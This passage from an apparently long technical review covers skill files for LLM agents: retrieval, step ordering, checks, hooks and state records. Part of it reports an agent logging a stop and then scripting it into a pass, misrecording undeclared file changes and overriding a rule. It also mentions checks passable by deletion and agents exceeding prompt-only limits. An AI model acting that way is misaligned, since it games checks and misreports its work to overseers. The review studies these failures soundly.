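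Claude lost most of its advantage before it had to search for skills. Letting it decide which skills to load lowered its success rate by 4.2 points. Adding distracting skills, for a total of five, lowered the rate to 43.5%, even though the right skills were still available. Claude loaded all of the benchmark's skills in 49% of runs without the distractors and in 31% with them.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which similar skills left success unchanged. The results probably differ because the agents opened different numbers of files. The agents in that experiment kept using the annotated skill in most runs, however large the pool, whereas Claude opened fewer of the right skills once there were distractors. If so, opening a few extra files is often safer than trying to pick exactly one. But loading skills isn't enough by itself. Kimi loaded at least one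 skill in 86% of runs when it could choose, and ordering it to load them all brought no improvement.

Searching the collection caused further losses. A single search using the task description put 47.0% of the benchmark's skills among the top five results. The figure rose to 65.5% when Claude could rewrite its queries and inspect the results.

Liu and colleagues then tried to improve the retrieved skills. In *query-specific refinement*, the agent reads the task and the retrieved skills, attempts a solution, and judges the attempt without seeing the real tests. It then writes new skills for the task, combining the useful parts of the retrieved ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that has no skills of its own, retrieval raised Claude's success rate from 57.7% to 61.4%, and refinement raised it to 65.5%. In one task, which involved splitting a neural network across several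 processors, the agent had opened only one of two useful skills and got the answer wrong. Refinement combined both into one new skill, and the agent's solution passed.

Some of that gain may come from the practice attempt, which gives the agent extra time on the task as well as a better skill. But practice can't explain the whole gain, because refinement didn't help Claude on SkillsBench when the collection lacked the benchmark's own skills (38.4% before, 37.9% after). When the collection included them, the success rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2%. Refinement seems to need good skills to start from. It also depends on the agent judging its own attempt correctly, and in the same setting Kimi's success rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7%.

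A method that uses less compute improves each skill in advance, without knowledge of the task. It raised Claude's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 1.9 points, to 63.3%, and its SkillsBench score by the same amount when the collection included the benchmark's own skills. When the collection lacked them, Claude's SkillsBench score fell by a point, but Qwen's rose from 19.7% to 24.6%. All the models in these experiments date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may select skills better.

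### Choosing skills as the task unfolds

Searching once, before work begins, is enough only if the task description reveals which skills the agent will need. In a long task, a need may appear only halfway through, for example when a database returns an unfamiliar error. Ordinary progressive disclosure allows for this because the list of skills stays in the context window and the agent can open one at any step. If the library is too large to list, the harness has to search again during the run, which is called *just-in-time retrieval*.

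In *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) first used AppWorld, a benchmark set in a simulated world of apps, to compare two ways of searching for skills. When the search used only the original instruction, the top three results included a skill that fitted the current stage of the task at 11.5% of decision points. Searching again with the latest observation raised this to 38.5%.

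Better matches didn't always lead to more finished tasks. Completion rose by 2.9 points on the easiest tasks and 5.6 on those of medium difficulty, but fell by 2.1 on the hardest. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to what they call *execution drift*, in which an agent keeps using skills that fit the current step but don't help finish the task. In their example of booking a trip, a skill for looking up a passport number is useful until the agent has saved the number, and using it again wastes steps. A skill for finding the cheapest fare may fit the current page but conflict with the departure time the user asked for.

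Giving the search the full history made its results slightly worse (34.6%). A short record of the goal, the interfaces already called and the failures so far worked better, and it reduced repeated exploration and conflicts with earlier decisions.

The system that Lin and colleagues built, JitSkill, works in a cycle:

1. It updates a written record of completed operations, their results and failed attempts.
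2. A trained model compresses the history into 16 vectors (lists of numbers), to keep information that the written record leaves out.
3. A second trained component ranks the skills against the record, the vectors and the current step.
4. The agent receives the best-ranked skills together with the record and the vectors, and takes its next action.

The small model Qwen3.8-27B completed 15.7% of SkillsBench tasks with JitSkill and 6.1% without skills. The best competing method that searched during the task reached 13.0%, and the best that searched beforehand reached 12.6%. JitSkill's lead over the closest competitor is only seven successes in 261 runs, which is weak evidence that it is the better system. On a benchmark of household tasks and another of customer service, its lead was two points or less.

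A comparison within JitSkill gives stronger evidence that the timing of the search matters. Fixing the choice of skills at the start, with nothing else changed, lowered success by 8.9 points on AppWorld and 10.7 points on the household tasks. Success also fell when the search continued but the agent didn't receive the record and vectors.

These gains may be smaller for larger models, which can probably keep better track of their own progress. JitSkill also needs training on earlier runs, and it feeds its vectors directly into the agent's input layer, so it can't work with models available only through a company's text interface. A harness for such a model could still keep the written record and search again at each step, but removing the vectors from JitSkill lowered its score by about six points.

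## How a skill fixes the order of steps

Once an agent has opened a skill, it can choose its next action by finding its place in the steps. The five steps of the invented `move-table` skill could come in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. But the agent can't copy rows into a table that doesn't exist, can't check a copy it hasn't made, and mustn't delete the source before checking the copy. It should also stop writes before copying, or new rows may arrive halfway through. Only two orders meet all these conditions, the one in the file and the same one with steps 1 and 2 swapped. The mistakes a capable model is likely to make are the ones that cause no immediate error, such as copying while another program is still writing to the source.

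The steps also help the agent resume interrupted work. Suppose the session crashes during the copy and a new one takes over. If the target table doesn't exist, the agent starts from the beginning. If it holds fewer rows than the source, the copy is unfinished. If the counts match, only the deletion remains. An agent without the steps would find two similar tables and might not know whether the user wanted to keep both.

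An ordinary SKILL.md doesn't record progress, so the agent has to infer it. *SKILL.state* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the record itself. At step t the model receives only

A_t = (P, Σ_t, O_t)

where P is the fixed procedure, Σ_t is a structured record of where the run stands, and O_t is the latest observation. The harness checks each change the model proposes to the record. The model never sees its earlier actions or reasoning, which keeps the prompt short, but it can't recover anything the record leaves out.

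Some steps in a numbered procedure are more useful than others. *SkillShapley* (2026) estimated how much each step of a skill adds to success using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a part's contribution over combinations of the other parts. The most valuable steps linked a condition to an action or a fallback, for example by specifying when to keep a job on its original machine in a factory schedule and when to consider another. One step in the scheduling skill had a value of 0.1155, while a sentence about the quirks of Word's file format scored −0.0194. Low-value steps were often correct but didn't change what the agent did next.

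A fixed order also helps only when a task requires a sequence of decisions. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) found no reliable gain from model-written procedures on 56 tasks that models answered in a single reply.

### The same runs as a skill and as workflow memory

A skill might help simply because it passes on experience, in any form. Jiang and colleagues, who ran the experiment on large skill pools in the previous section, also tested this. They chose tasks that an agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed. For each task, they put together sets of five earlier runs in six mixes, from five successes to five failures.

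Each set of five runs yielded two kinds of help. One was workflow memory, the cleaned records of the runs, added to the task instruction. The other was a SKILL.md file that a language model wrote from the same records, following a template with sections for preconditions, steps, common failures and verification. An agent then attempted the same task with the workflow memory, with the skill, or with neither.

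For a detailed comparison, they matched runs on the same task and mix into 528 triples, with one run of each kind. The triples came from 88 tasks, most of them command-line work. A language-model judge read the three runs in each triple and classified how each ended. The table shows overall success and the most informative kinds of failure.

| Share of runs | No help | Workflow memory | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
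| Success | 59.1% | 55.9% | 61.9% |
| Failure in setting up the environment | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Output in the wrong format | 7.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Wrong algorithm | 8.3% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Solution checked without running it | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Out of time | 1.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Guidance misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Agents with skills scored 6.06 percentage points higher than agents with workflow memory (95% interval 0.76 to 11.36) and 2.84 points higher than agents with no help (−2.27 to 7.95). The second interval includes zero, so this sample doesn't establish that skills are better than no help. Workflow memory's largest disadvantage was that agents ran out of time. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to failed attempts and long explorations left in the records, which distract the agent.

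Skills nearly eliminated failures in setting up the environment. Written procedures suit this task because once someone has found the right sequence of installation commands, the next agent can repeat it. But agents chose the wrong algorithm almost as often with a skill as without one.

The small overall gain combines two larger, opposite changes. Failures in carrying out and checking the work fell from 37.3% of runs to 23.5%, while failures to apply guidance properly or stay within limits rose from 3.6% to 14.8%. Some of that rise probably comes from how the failures were labeled. When an agent with a skill picks a bad algorithm, the judge can attribute the failure to ignoring the skill, which makes little sense for an agent without one.

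### Procedural anchoring

Jiang and colleagues conclude that skills work mainly through *procedural anchoring*. A skill makes the agent's choice and order of steps more consistent, rather than supplying facts the agent lacked. The judge chose procedural anchoring as the mechanism in 65.7% of skill cases and supplying missing knowledge in 4.5%.

These percentages are weak evidence about causes. The label covers checklists and verification plans as well as ordered steps, and the template put all of these into every skill. The judge also overestimated how often skills led to success. It labelled 61.6% of the runs with skills as successes guided by the skill and only 0.2% as successes the agent achieved by itself, although agents with no help solved 59.1% of the same tasks. It also applied the label "skill-guided success" to 10.4% of the runs without a skill.

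A human annotator checked the list of outcome types, confirming that 238 descriptions of runs matched the records and agreeing with the model on how to group them in 95.8% of cases. The annotator did not check the mechanism labels, which come from the judge alone.

One of the matched examples shows how hard it can be to distinguish advice about order from knowledge. The task was to speed up a shopping site without bypassing the outside services it depends on. At checkout the site fetches a user, some settings and a profile, and it can't request the profile until it knows the user. The agent with workflow memory produced code that waited for both the user and the settings before requesting the profile. That code took 915 milliseconds, over the limit of 800. The other agent followed its skill's advice to start a dependent request as soon as its prerequisite arrives, and its code took about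 712 milliseconds and passed every test. The advice is about order, but it is also a programming technique, so a judge could reasonably have called it knowledge.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. The no-help figure appears to come from just 88 runs, one per task, with each run counted in six triples. If so, the intervals are probably too narrow. The full benchmark results, with five attempts per task, look better for skills. They are averaged below over the six mixes, for OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro.

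| Agent and benchmark | No help | Workflow memory | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.4% | 36.5% | 69.6% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 57.4% | 62.4% |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9% | 65.4% | 65.9% |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.0% | 58.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemini, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 51.7% | 61.9% |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2% | 60.4% | 56.4% |

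Agents with skills scored at least ten points higher than agents with no help in five of the six rows. The difference between skills and workflow memory varied much more, from 33 points better in the first row to four points worse in the last. In every row, skills made from five successful runs raised scores by 11 to 29 points over no help, while skills made from five failed runs lowered them.

All of these figures come from agents repeating the tasks that had produced their skills. The template included an instruction to leave out task-specific paths and data, but the results still provide little evidence about new tasks. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones have surpassed them.

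A smaller test compared skills with other short procedures. On 26 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts each, Gemini succeeded 50.0% of the time with no help and 47.7% with a plan of three to five steps drawn from the task instruction. With a template drawn from earlier runs, which told the agent to define its tests first, the success rate was 59.2%. It was 62.3% with workflow memory and 79.2% with skills, both apparently built only from successful runs. The short plan ordered the steps, but Gemini could probably have written the same plan itself. A fixed order seems to help most when it reflects lessons from earlier attempts.

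The form of a skill may matter less when the alternative is another well-written document. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) compared different presentations of the same skills on part of SkillsBench. Presentation made a smaller and less stable difference than having a skill at all. The two studies are compatible, because Jiang and colleagues compared a written procedure with records of whole runs.

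### Leaving the order to software

An agent can read an ordered skill correctly and still skip a step. For example, it may report that a check failed and then stop, although the skill requires it to revise the work. *HEXIS* (WorldBuilder013 and Li, 2026) tries to prevent this by converting skills into state machines, programs that track the current stage and determine the next one. The model still does the work within each stage. In a state-machine version of `move-table`, the model might write the query that counts the rows, while the software compares the counts and allows deletion only if they match.

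The researchers tested four small or mid-sized models on spreadsheets, mathematics, data analysis and questions about long collections of web pages. The state machines beat the plain skills in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations and tied in the other, and the average gain was 16.2 points. The gains were largest in mathematics (31 to 38 points) and smallest in data analysis (2 to 4 points), where agents with the plain skill already did well.

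The machines had an advantage because a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, had built them from practice runs as well as from the skill. But when WorldBuilder013 and Li gave the agents the same machines as text, success fell by 16.8 points, which roughly cancels the gain, so the extra content can't explain the improvement. Enforcing the order probably explains much of it, but the machines also show the agent only the information each stage needs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

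*SkillSentry* (2026) found that giving agents suggestions and warnings at the step they concerned, instead of putting the same guidance in the system prompt, raised success by 5.8% on average.

*Hierarchical task networks* are an older way of having software keep steps in order. They come from automated planning and split a task into ordered subtasks repeatedly, until each is small enough to carry out directly. In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2026) used such a network to book trips. The agent first had to understand the request, then choose a departing flight, a returning flight and a hotel. Choosing a flight had two subtasks, learning to use the flight-search tool and writing the chosen flight in the notes. The software gave the model one subtask at a time and moved on only when a second model call judged it complete.

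If P(κ_j) is the chance of completing subtask j, splitting the task helps when

P(whole task at once) < P(κ_1) × P(κ_2) × … × P(κ_n)

Hsiao and colleagues expect this to hold because a model makes better choices when it has less to consider. The formula assumes independent steps, as does the arithmetic of long chains. That assumption is plausible only if the checks between subtasks catch mistakes.

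On 43 travel requests, the open model GPT-oss-120b never chose the first flight correctly without a network. With a hand-written network, it chose the first flight correctly 81% of the time, both flights 60% of the time, and the flights and hotel 40% of the time. On block-stacking puzzles, the same model kept a 70% success rate as the puzzles got harder, compared with less than 5% without the network. Networks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro also led to better results than no network, but their results were mixed compared with those of the hand-written ones.

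These gains are probably smaller than the comparison with the baseline suggests. Without a network, GPT-oss-120b often alternated between reading the same two files until it ran out of steps, because it never took notes on them. On some tasks, adding the need for notes to the stated goal was enough to reduce the problem. Nemotron-70b took notes without prompting, and its success on 20 recipe problems still rose from 50% to 80%. That is a large improvement, but the sample is small and both models are old.

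### Prerequisites instead of a list

A numbered list often imposes more order than the task requires. In `move-table`, the agent can stop writes before or after it creates the empty table. A *goal graph* records only the dependencies. Each node is a goal, and each edge connects it to another goal the agent must achieve first. For `move-table`, edges connect deleting the source table to matching counts, and matching counts to a finished copy, but no edge connects stopping writes to creating the empty table.

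In *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs*, Leung, Wang and Shen (2025) built a goal-oriented graph for Minecraft from wiki pages and crafting recipes. Given a goal such as a diamond axe, a program follows the edges back to raw materials and lists everything needed. A model then uses the graph and the list to write a plan. The researchers tested two models on 66 tasks, with 30 runs of each.

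On the easiest tasks, the graph made little difference compared with the best alternative. On the diamond tasks, Llama 3.2 Vision succeeded 66.1% of the time with the graph and never with any of the three alternatives, one of which used the same wiki pages and recipes in a different kind of graph. Gemma 3 succeeded 31.7% of the time with the graph and 11.5% with the best alternative.

A further test separated the graph from the list. The table shows the share of written plans that could achieve their goal.

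| Information given to the model | Llama 3.2 Vision | Qwen 2.5 VL | Gemma 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 32% | 26% | 32% |
| Goal graph only | 14% | 22% | 37% |
| Materials list only | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| Both | 100% | 98% | 83% |

Reading the dependencies barely helped these models. They needed a program to follow the dependencies and do the arithmetic, much as the models in *HEXIS* needed software to run the machine. The scoring favours the list somewhat, because it uses the same graph to decide what a plan requires. Newer models could probably work out more of the list themselves.

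A harness can use a goal graph as advice in the prompt or as a gate that rejects any action whose prerequisites are unmet. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) warn in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* that both uses depend on someone correctly judging which goals the agent has reached. If the model marks "row counts match" as done without counting, the record looks correct and the deletion goes ahead. They recommend requiring evidence from the environment for important goals. They note that Minecraft is the only domain in which anyone has tested these graphs.

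### Walkthroughs without the detours

Dependencies can also show which parts of an earlier run to throw away. A successful run usually contains dead ends, and an agent that copies it will repeat them. *Success Leaves Detours*, by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), presents Trace, a program that turns such runs into short walkthroughs.

In one example, an agent in a text game walks south and back north, asks a technician about a gate, searches a desk, takes an access code and opens the gate. Only the last action earns a reward. Trace starts from the open gate and works backwards. It keeps the action that opened the gate, then finds the action that supplied the code, then whatever made the code available. Nothing later depended on the walk south and back, so Trace removes it.

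To learn what an action requires, Trace compares attempts across several runs. For an action a and a fact f, such as having the code, it calculates

Nec(f, a) = P(a succeeds | f is present) − P(a succeeds | f is absent)

and treats f as a likely prerequisite if the score is high and both groups contain enough attempts. This measures association only. A fact that merely tends to accompany success can also score well.

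The finished walkthrough lists the conditions for starting, the steps, and tests for completion and failure. Each step has a precondition, an action and an expected effect, so an agent can compare the current state with the steps and resume partway through.

Chen and colleagues had three open models attempt the same tasks ten times each, in text games, science exercises and online shopping. Trace had the highest average score in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and averaged 30% above the strongest competing method. With GPT-OSS-20B, adding the backward search raised the average score from 18% to 25% of the maximum on the science exercises and from 31% to 38% on the games. Writing the steps in the stricter format cut actions per success from 29.4 to 17.8 on the science exercises and from 42.7 to 21.9 on the games. Offering the agent only walkthroughs whose prerequisites it had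 already met also reduced premature attempts.

In one test on the games, only 31% of attempts to follow a walkthrough reached its end. The models were small and were repeating tasks they had already tried, conditions in which a cleaned record should help most.

### When a fixed order gets in the way

Leung and colleagues expect an explicit order of steps to help when people have already documented the procedure, the task divides into goals with clear prerequisites, and success depends on meeting those goals in sequence. Moving a database table fits this description well. A fixed workflow is also cheaper, because the model doesn't have to reconsider the whole plan at each step. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), fixed workflows cost less than half as much on average as an agent that chose freely among the same tools.

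The approach suits exploratory or creative work less well, because nobody can list the goals in advance. Debugging is an intermediate case, because the programmer tests, fixes and tests again, and the goal graphs built so far don't allow cycles. A SKILL.md can include an instruction to repeat two steps until the tests pass, and the state machines in *HEXIS* allow loops with a limit on the number of repetitions.

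A procedure can also cause the narrowing it is meant to prevent. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent designed and tested new neural networks under a workflow that always selected the best result so far, and it kept building on its current best design. The study attributes this mainly to the workflow and only slightly to the model's own tendencies. Yet a single instruction document, which the researchers rewrote whenever the agent drifted, kept it on task more reliably than changing the model did. These are qualitative judgements from one research programme, but they suggest that the problem was the particular steps in the workflow, which the researchers could correct.

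A stricter order requires its author to foresee more cases. Suppose the target database in `move-table` already contains another team's table with the same name. Step 2 calls for an empty table, and the file doesn't cover this case. An agent reading the skill as text might notice the problem and ask the user, or it might empty the other team's table. A state machine would do whatever its author had specified for a failed step. WorldBuilder013 and Li acknowledge that their machines may lack any branch that appears in neither the skill nor the practice runs. It is therefore safer to enforce only the few dependencies whose violation would do lasting damage, such as comparing before deleting, and let the agent rearrange the other steps.

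## Constraints, checks and stopping conditions

Besides its steps, a skill can contain prohibitions, intermediate checks and a test for whether the task is finished. The invented `move-table` skill has one of each: the rule against deleting the source table before the row counts match, the comparison of counts in step 4, and the section headed "Finished when".

A prohibition applies throughout the run, including in situations that no step covers. Suppose both databases share a disk that fills up during the copy. An agent looking for space might delete the source table, since it is large and due for deletion anyway, and only the prohibition rules this out.

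An intermediate check establishes the fact that the prohibition depends on. Without step 4, the agent would have to take the copy command's success message as proof that every row had arrived. *SkillNEO* (2026), which improves skills by evolutionary search, gives an example in which agents had to build an interactive web page. With the original skill, agents wrote the files and checked their syntax but never tried the page out, and all three runs failed because the pop-up labels didn't work. The improved skill required the agent to test the page as displayed, and all three runs passed all 15 tests. A check can only catch problems in what it covers. In a simulation task, one agent checked its overall figures but still failed because it had left out the emergency behaviour.

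Skill authors often neglect constraints, checks and stopping conditions. *StructureClaw* (2026) audited its own library of 43 engineering skills and found that the worst weakness was failure handling in 15 of them and missing or poor confirmation points in another 10. One revision required the agent to check, before running the solver, that a modelled structure couldn't slide or fold freely.

*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) warns that changing an earlier result may invalidate checks that have already passed. If another program writes to the source table after step 4, the matching counts no longer show that deletion is safe.

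Without a finishing test, an agent might stop after a successful copy, leaving two copies of the table and the source closed to new data. It might also treat the skill's last step as the end of the task and skip the validation it usually does, as happened in one case in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026). `move-table` names only success as an ending, while *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends naming every way a run can end: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, or out of budget.

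### Who decides that the work is finished

In many harnesses, a step ends when the agent reports that it has finished. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, instead give the decision to a separate checking program that the agent can't edit, and they limit the number of attempts. If step v allows m_v attempts, and the run allows R repairs in which a later failure sends work back to an earlier step, the total number of attempts is at most

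(R + 1) × (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_n)

Five steps with three attempts each and two repairs could therefore take up to 45 attempts. The limit R has to cover the whole run. Each repair restores the attempts already used, so if every step had its own allowance of repairs, two steps could send work back to each other forever.

A separate checker can still pass bad work. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks that an agent could satisfy by deleting the thing being checked, all in code that had passed review and shipped. In `move-table`, a check that every source row also exists in the target would have this flaw, because it would pass if the source table were empty.

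The researchers also warn about checks that rely on a value supplied by the agent. The "Finished when" check is one example, because it uses the agent's row count from step 1, which may be wrong. After repairing their checks, the researchers tested them on 209 deliberately damaged results, and the checks caught all of them. The checks then missed a new kind of damage 23.3% of the time, so catching every familiar failure is weak evidence that checks will catch unfamiliar ones.

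### Why a written rule can lapse

A rule in a skill is text in the model's context window, and nothing forces the model to obey it. The rule also becomes a smaller part of that context as the run goes on. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) points out that even code in a SKILL.md may be adapted or ignored by an agent unless the harness enforces it.

*How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (July 2026) tested whether a code-auditing agent is more likely to break rules when its context is longer. The agent was OpenAI's Codex running the small model GPT-5.4-mini, and its output had to pass 24 fixed checks. With a context of about 11,000 characters, 8 of 10 runs passed, compared with 3 of 10 at about 299,000 characters, whether or not the added text was relevant.

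The difference between 8 and 3 passes could be chance (p = 0.07). Combining the two long conditions gives 6 passes in 20 and a p-value of about 0.02, but combining them after seeing the results makes that figure less convincing. The agent passed every run of a second task, short and long, so no particular length reliably causes failure. The long context was roughly 75,000 tokens, well within the windows of current models, so the agent probably still had every rule in its context when it broke one.

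Even in the long contexts, agents met over 92% of the requirements, but many runs failed because a run had to pass all 24 checks. If each check passes independently with probability q, the whole run passes with probability q²⁴. A q of about 99.1% gives a run pass rate of 80%, and lowering q by four percentage points, to 95.1%, cuts that rate to 30%.

Larger models let rules lapse too. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied nine pieces of their own work with Claude Code. Where full records survive, the work ran almost entirely on Claude Opus 5. A main agent gave each task to a second agent, with a list of the files it could change. After each block of tasks, the main agent had to compare the project folder with an earlier inventory and stop if any other file had changed. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks, but the check stopped the work in only four of those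 cases. In one case, the agent logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, and the agent carried on anyway.

The agent was less reckless than these figures suggest. Six of the 11 changes came from file-synchronisation software, and three involved changes that the researchers had requested or authorised. Only one came from the second agent on its own initiative. Still, the agent decided which changes mattered, which the rule didn't allow. The true number of changes is also higher. The agent kept the log itself, and Abdo and Brom found further undeclared changes in entries it had marked as clean.

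The workflow called for one review of each document, but in three projects the same agent ordered 51 extra reviews. Thirty of these followed a review that had found nothing serious enough to block the work, and they used about half of all tokens spent on reviewing.

### Four ways to keep a rule in force

A skill author or harness developer can do more than write a rule once. The table lists four methods from weakest to strongest.

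| Method | In `move-table` | How the rule can still fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restate the rule | Repeat the ban on deletion just before step 5 | The agent reads it and deletes the table anyway |
| Use an external checklist | A reviewer works through a fixed list that includes the row counts | Nobody starts the review, or the agent ignores its findings |
| Run a check through a hook | The harness counts the rows after every copy and reports the result | The agent sees the mismatch and carries on |
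| Refuse the step in code | The harness rejects the deletion while the counts differ | The agent deletes the data in a way the code doesn't recognise |

Restating a rule can work well when the work follows soon after. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot by Qu and colleagues that tested Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 on 76 pairs of scenarios. The agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs, but never when the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope. Abdo and Brom ended every task with a similar paragraph, and the second agent left only one undeclared change in the project folder. They had no runs without the paragraph, so they can't credit it with the result. Each task also went to a fresh agent, which kept the paragraph closer to the work than a rule given at the start of a run with hundreds of steps.

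In the code-audit study, all 10 runs with a detailed external checklist passed, compared with 5 of 10 runs with a generic instruction for the agent to check itself (p = 0.03). The checklist was external and also more specific, so the experiment doesn't show which difference helped. An agent might do nearly as well by working through the same detailed list itself.

Checklists can also produce false alarms. The reviewer in Abdo and Brom's workflow used a fixed list of defects for each stage and reported defects in 106 of 111 reviews, although its instructions described a clean report as the usual result. Nobody established how many of its 508 findings were real.

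Hooks run checks without relying on the agent to remember them. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes them as commands, prompts and other actions that run automatically at specific points in a Claude Code session. A harness can also run a hook on a timer, for example to give a research agent a checklist every hour. Anthropic's *hooks guide* recommends using hooks to turn suggestions in a prompt into code that runs every time. Anthropic also lets hooks use a Claude model to judge cases that a fixed rule can't handle, although the model can judge wrongly.

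A hook that runs before a tool call can also block the call, which makes it the strongest of the four methods. For `move-table`, it might work like this:

```text
Before each database command:
  If the command deletes the source table:
    Count the rows in both tables.
    If the counts differ, refuse and report both numbers.
```

The hook makes its own count, so a miscount by the agent doesn't affect it. It is a strong check only if the agent can't change it, and Claude Code keeps hooks in a settings file that an agent with enough access could edit. *Introducing Consort* (2026) therefore distinguishes instructions and editable tests from controls that the agent can't change.

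*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared limits in code with limits in a prompt. One agent translated parts of a physics program from Fortran to C++ while another reviewed the work. In eight runs, software called CodeScribe inspected every tool call before carrying it out and capped the number of turns, and no agent exceeded the cap. In three others, Claude Code received similar limits only as instructions, and its agents often exceeded the turn limit, once taking 67 turns when the maximum was 30.

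With Claude Opus 5, runs with and without enforced limits finished about the same number of files, 12 to 15 per run. The runs with enforced limits cost $0.95 to $1.07 per file, and the others cost $1.18 and $1.88. CodeScribe also controlled how the model's input was stored and reused, so the limits may not explain the whole saving.

Each refusal also uses up one of the agent's turns. Two CodeScribe runs with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 needed 130 and 148 tool calls per file, compared with 25 to 30 for Opus 5, partly because Sonnet's commands failed or were refused more often.

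### Checks before and after each step

SKILL.nb, the system built by El Hattami and colleagues, turns parts of a procedure into code and leaves the rest as text. It stores the procedure as a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. Each step has the form

s_i = (I_i, P_i, C_i, Γ_i, M_i)

where I_i is the step's intent, P_i the instructions in text, C_i optional code, Γ_i a pair of checks called gates, and M_i information for finding the step again. The system carries out a step as follows:

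1. The first gate tests whether the conditions for starting hold. If they don't, the agent tries to repair the problem.
2. The system runs the code, if the step has any.
3. The second gate tests the result. If the result fails, the agent follows the text instructions instead, and if those fail too, it works from the intent alone.
4. The step ends when a result passes the second gate. If none does within the retry limit, the step fails.

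One of the notebooks submits a proposed code change on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Before the first step, a gate confirms that the user is logged in. Afterwards, another gate confirms that the page has fields for the source and target branches. Both gates check only what is visible in the browser and have no access to the benchmark's answers.

A step gains code once enough earlier runs support it, and returns to text if the code keeps needing repair. Code can break when a website changes. In GitLab 15.7, the link to a project's history showed the number of commits, while later versions have a separate History button. A script that clicks the old link fails in those versions, but an instruction to open the project's history still makes sense.

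El Hattami and colleagues tested this by building notebooks on GitLab 15.7 and reusing them on version 18.9. SKILL.nb completed 111 of 180 tasks with the old notebooks and 110 when it started from scratch. Agent Workflow Memory, the system of annotated routines from websites, fell from 88 successes to 62 when it reused its old routines. Both systems used GPT-5.3-Codex.

The researchers also removed one part of SKILL.nb at a time and ran each version on 258 difficult web tasks.

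| Version | Tasks completed | Earlier successes lost after updates | Maintenance tokens per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 38.4% | 3.3% | 36,000 |
| Text only | 33.3% | 8.8% | 57,000 |
| Code only, no fallback to text | 31.0% | 14.7% | 42,000 |
| No gates | 32.6% | 18.6% | 45,000 |
| Unreliable code never returns to text | 34.1% | 12.4% | 47,000 |

The full system did best on all three measures, but the differences in completed tasks are uncertain. Its 95% interval, 32.6% to 44.4%, overlaps with every other version's, and each version went through the tasks only once. There is stronger evidence that gates keep updates from breaking tasks the system could already complete. Without gates, updates broke 18.6% of earlier successes instead of 3.3%, probably because faulty repairs could enter the notebooks unchecked.

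### Replacing the history with a record

The *SKILL.state* harness limits context growth by showing the model only the skill, a record of the current state and the latest observation. For `move-table`, the record might hold the original row count, whether writes have stopped and how many rows the agent has copied.

The main test simulated a warehouse with 500 shelves, where an agent running Gemini 3 Flash stored, moved and shipped items. Every version of the agent received the same instructions at every step, and the versions differed only in how they handled the history. Each score is the share of correct actions, averaged over five simulated sequences.

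| Length of run | Full history | Summary and recent steps | Full history plus record | SKILL.state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 steps | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 200 steps | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Tokens used over 200 steps | 2.6 million | 6.2 million | 5.0 million | 0.12 million |

With a full history, the model rereads all earlier steps at each new step, so total token use grows roughly with the square of the run's length. With SKILL.state, token use grows in proportion to the length. Going from 10 steps to 200 multiplied token use by about 276 with the full history and by about 21 with SKILL.state. But even a score of 0.94 means 6% of the actions were wrong, so a 200-step run would rarely be free of mistakes.

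Shorter prompts alone don't explain the gain. With the other versions' prompts cut to about the same size for 100 steps, an agent with only the most recent steps scored 0.18 and one with a short summary scored 0.52. Both lost track of where items were. The record also helped the agent recover from state drift. After someone secretly moved an item, SKILL.state corrected its record as soon as an alert arrived, while the other versions kept acting on the old location for five to eight steps. All of them failed when the hidden change was a cancelled order.

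SKILL.state also did best on public benchmarks. It solved 54.2% of a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 46.4% for the best alternative, and led by four to seven points on customer-service tasks. In a simulated software project, it scored lower than the full history plus record at 25 steps (0.88 against 0.94) but higher at 100 steps (0.78 against 0.63).

SKILL.state depends on the model keeping the record accurately. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, scored only 0.42 after 100 warehouse steps, and in 68% of its errors it had accidentally overwritten or dropped existing entries. The harness can reject badly formatted entries but can't detect false entries that are formatted correctly.

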